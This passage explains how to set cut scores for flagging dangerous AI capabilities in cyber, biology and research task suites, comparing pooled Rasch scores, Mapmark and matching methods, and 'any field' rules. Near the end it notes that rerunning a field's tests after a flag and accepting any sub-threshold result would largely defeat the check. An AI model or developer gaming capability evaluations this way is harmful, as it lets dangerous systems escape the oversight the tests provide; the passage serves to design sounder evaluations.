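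Suppose an AI model passes C1, all four biology tasks and R1. Under the one-parameter model, six passes out of twelve is the expected score at an ability of 0.5, so the AI's estimated ability is 0.5. That is below the cut score, even though the AI passed every biology task that the judge considered dangerous.

The standard error of this estimate is about 0.7, so twelve tasks can't clearly separate an ability of 0.5 from one of 1. A longer suite would reduce the error but wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that the estimate in the one-parameter model depends only on the number of tasks passed. *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?* traces this property to Georg Rasch. A system that passes three cyber tasks, two biology tasks and one research task also gets 0.5.

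Evaluators could notice the problem, because a system with an ability of 0.5 in every field would pass exactly one cyber, four biology and one research task only about once in 1,000 runs. When systems' strengths differ this much between fields, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, recommends limiting the claim to a set of items that measure one ability, or using a statistical model with several abilities. Evaluators can check for such differences more easily than schools can, because they can give an AI system the same task many times and estimate its chance of success directly.

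Letting tasks differ in discrimination doesn't solve the problem. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that two models with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates. If the biology tasks had twice the discrimination of the others, the biology specialist's estimate would rise from 0.5 to 1.1, above the cut score. But the estimate for a cyber specialist that passed all four cyber tasks, one biology task and one research task would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The change would favour the biology specialist for reasons unrelated to which model is more dangerous.

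### Matching with one booklet

For item-descriptor matching, the organisers put all twelve tasks in one ordered booklet. Several tasks are equally difficult, so they list ties in the order cyber, biology, research:

| Page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | C1 | C2 | B1 | C3 | **B2** | R1 | **C4** | **B3** | R2 | **B4** | R3 | **R4** |

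The threshold region starts at B2, the first task matched to the dangerous level. It should end just before three such matches in a row, but the booklet never has more than two in a row, so the region has no end.

If the organisers list R2 before C4, which is equally difficult, then C4, B3 and B4 form a run of three and the region closes after R2. The midpoint rule now gives a cut score of 0.5. The judge's view of each task and the task difficulties are unchanged, so whether the panel has a cut score depends on the arbitrary order of tied tasks.

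Counting mismatches avoids this problem. A cut score between 0 and 1 leaves three tasks on the wrong side (B2 below it, R2 and R3 above it), and a cut score in any other gap between difficulties leaves at least four. However, the biology specialist's estimated ability is 0.5, midway between 0 and 1. A cut score of 0.4 would flag the specialist and one of 0.6 would not, but both leave the same three mismatches, so the count gives no reason to prefer either.

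The judge's answers alternate because danger begins at a different difficulty in each field, even if she was completely sure of every match.

### One cut score for each field

When the organisers sort the tasks by field, each set of matches changes only once:

| | All tasks together | Cyber | Biology | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapmark | 1, as a compromise | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Matching | No closed region, or 0 to 1 by counting mismatches | 0 to 1 | -1 to 0 | 2 to 3 |

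In the Mapmark row, the judges get the 40% they wanted for biology and the 60% they wanted for research, and keep the original cut score for cyber. The two rows are similar only because the opinions invented for this example are similar, so they are not evidence that real panels would agree across methods.

The biology specialist now exceeds the biology cut score under either method. It passed all four biology tasks, which is the highest possible score, although the one-parameter model has no finite ability estimate for a system that passes every task. The comparison would have been misleading if the panel had run Mapmark on the whole suite and matching on each field. Matching would have looked much better, but mostly because the fields were separated.

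Four tasks per field are still too few for the run-of-three rule. It works only in biology, where B2, B3 and B4 all match the dangerous level. In cyber and research only the last task does, so the region doesn't close in either field. The Council of Europe's version also requires three matches to the lower level first, so it needs at least six tasks, and six are enough only if the change falls exactly in the middle.

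Mapmark has its own difficulty with so few tasks. Its chart for biology alone would have a single column, unless the organisers split the four biology tasks into narrower domains. With one column, judges would choose a percentage for the whole field, without the contrast between easy and hard domains that made the chart useful in mathematics.

### Flagging a system for any one field

With separate cut scores, the panel also needs a rule for combining the results. An "any field" rule flags a system for closer investigation if it reaches the cut score in at least one field. Averaging the scores instead lets weakness in one field offset strength in another.

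Suppose the panel places each field's cut score at the first task matched to the dangerous level. The cut scores are then 1 for cyber, 0 for biology and 3 for research. A system reaches one of them if it passes all four cyber tasks, two biology tasks or all four research tasks. Passing three cyber tasks gives an estimated ability of 0.89, just short of 1. The pooled cut score of 1 requires passing eight of the twelve tasks, because passing seven gives 0.97.

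The next table compares the rules for two systems. The biology specialist has abilities of -2 in cyber, 2 in biology and 0 in research. The safe system is one unit below the cut score in every field, with abilities of 0, -1 and 2.

| Rule | Chance of flagging the specialist | Chance of flagging the safe system |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 12 tasks | 3% | 10% |
| At least 6 of 12 tasks | 33% | 55% |
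| Any field | 98% | 35% |

Lowering the pooled cut score doesn't fix the averaged rule, because the total score puts the two systems in the wrong order. The specialist passes 4.9 tasks on average, and the safe system passes 5.7.

The any-field rule catches almost every specialist like this one, but it also flags the safe system about a third of the time, compared with a tenth under the eight-task rule. Which rule is better depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. With 20 such safe systems for every specialist, the any-field rule is better if a missed danger is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm only leads to more testing, a missed danger seems likely to be much worse than that.

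The combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the fields' separate rates. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes this limit for two medical tests when a patient counts as positive if either test is positive, a rule that also catches more true cases. The limit also holds for three tests. In the example, the separate rates are 9%, 22% and 9%, so the combined rate could not exceed 39%.

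Moving a field's cut score reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and with four tasks even the smallest move changes both substantially. If the cyber rule required three tasks instead of four, the chance of flagging a system exactly at the cyber cut score would rise from 31% to 78%, and the chance of a false alarm for a system one unit below would rise from 9% to 45%.

Medical and dental schools face a similar choice. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that averaged scores tend to be more reliable. The average uses more questions, whereas with separate pass marks the decision can depend on the least reliable part.

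*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) measured this in an exam for 147 medical students at Heidelberg. Failing any one of the three parts was enough to fail overall, just as reaching any one cut score is enough to flag a system. Each part had a reliability above 0.75, but the agreement between the overall decision and students' estimated true standing was only 0.49 on kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was low partly because few students failed, and truly dangerous systems may be rare too.

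Retests weakened the exam further. If students could repeat each part twice without learning anything in between, only about half of those below the required standard would fail in the end. A developer would create the same problem by rerunning a field's tests after a flag and accepting any result below the cut score. A system exactly at the biology cut score has a 55% chance of a flag on one run. If a result below the cut score on either of two further runs could clear the flag, and the runs were independent, the chance of the system remaining flagged would fall to 16%.

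The any-field rule fits threats for which skill in one field is enough. Some attacks might need skill in two, such as breaking into a laboratory's computers and then using the biological data inside. For those, a panel could flag a system only if it reaches both cut scores. That would reduce false alarms but miss more of the dangerous systems. If each test catches 80% of them, requiring both might catch as few as 60%.
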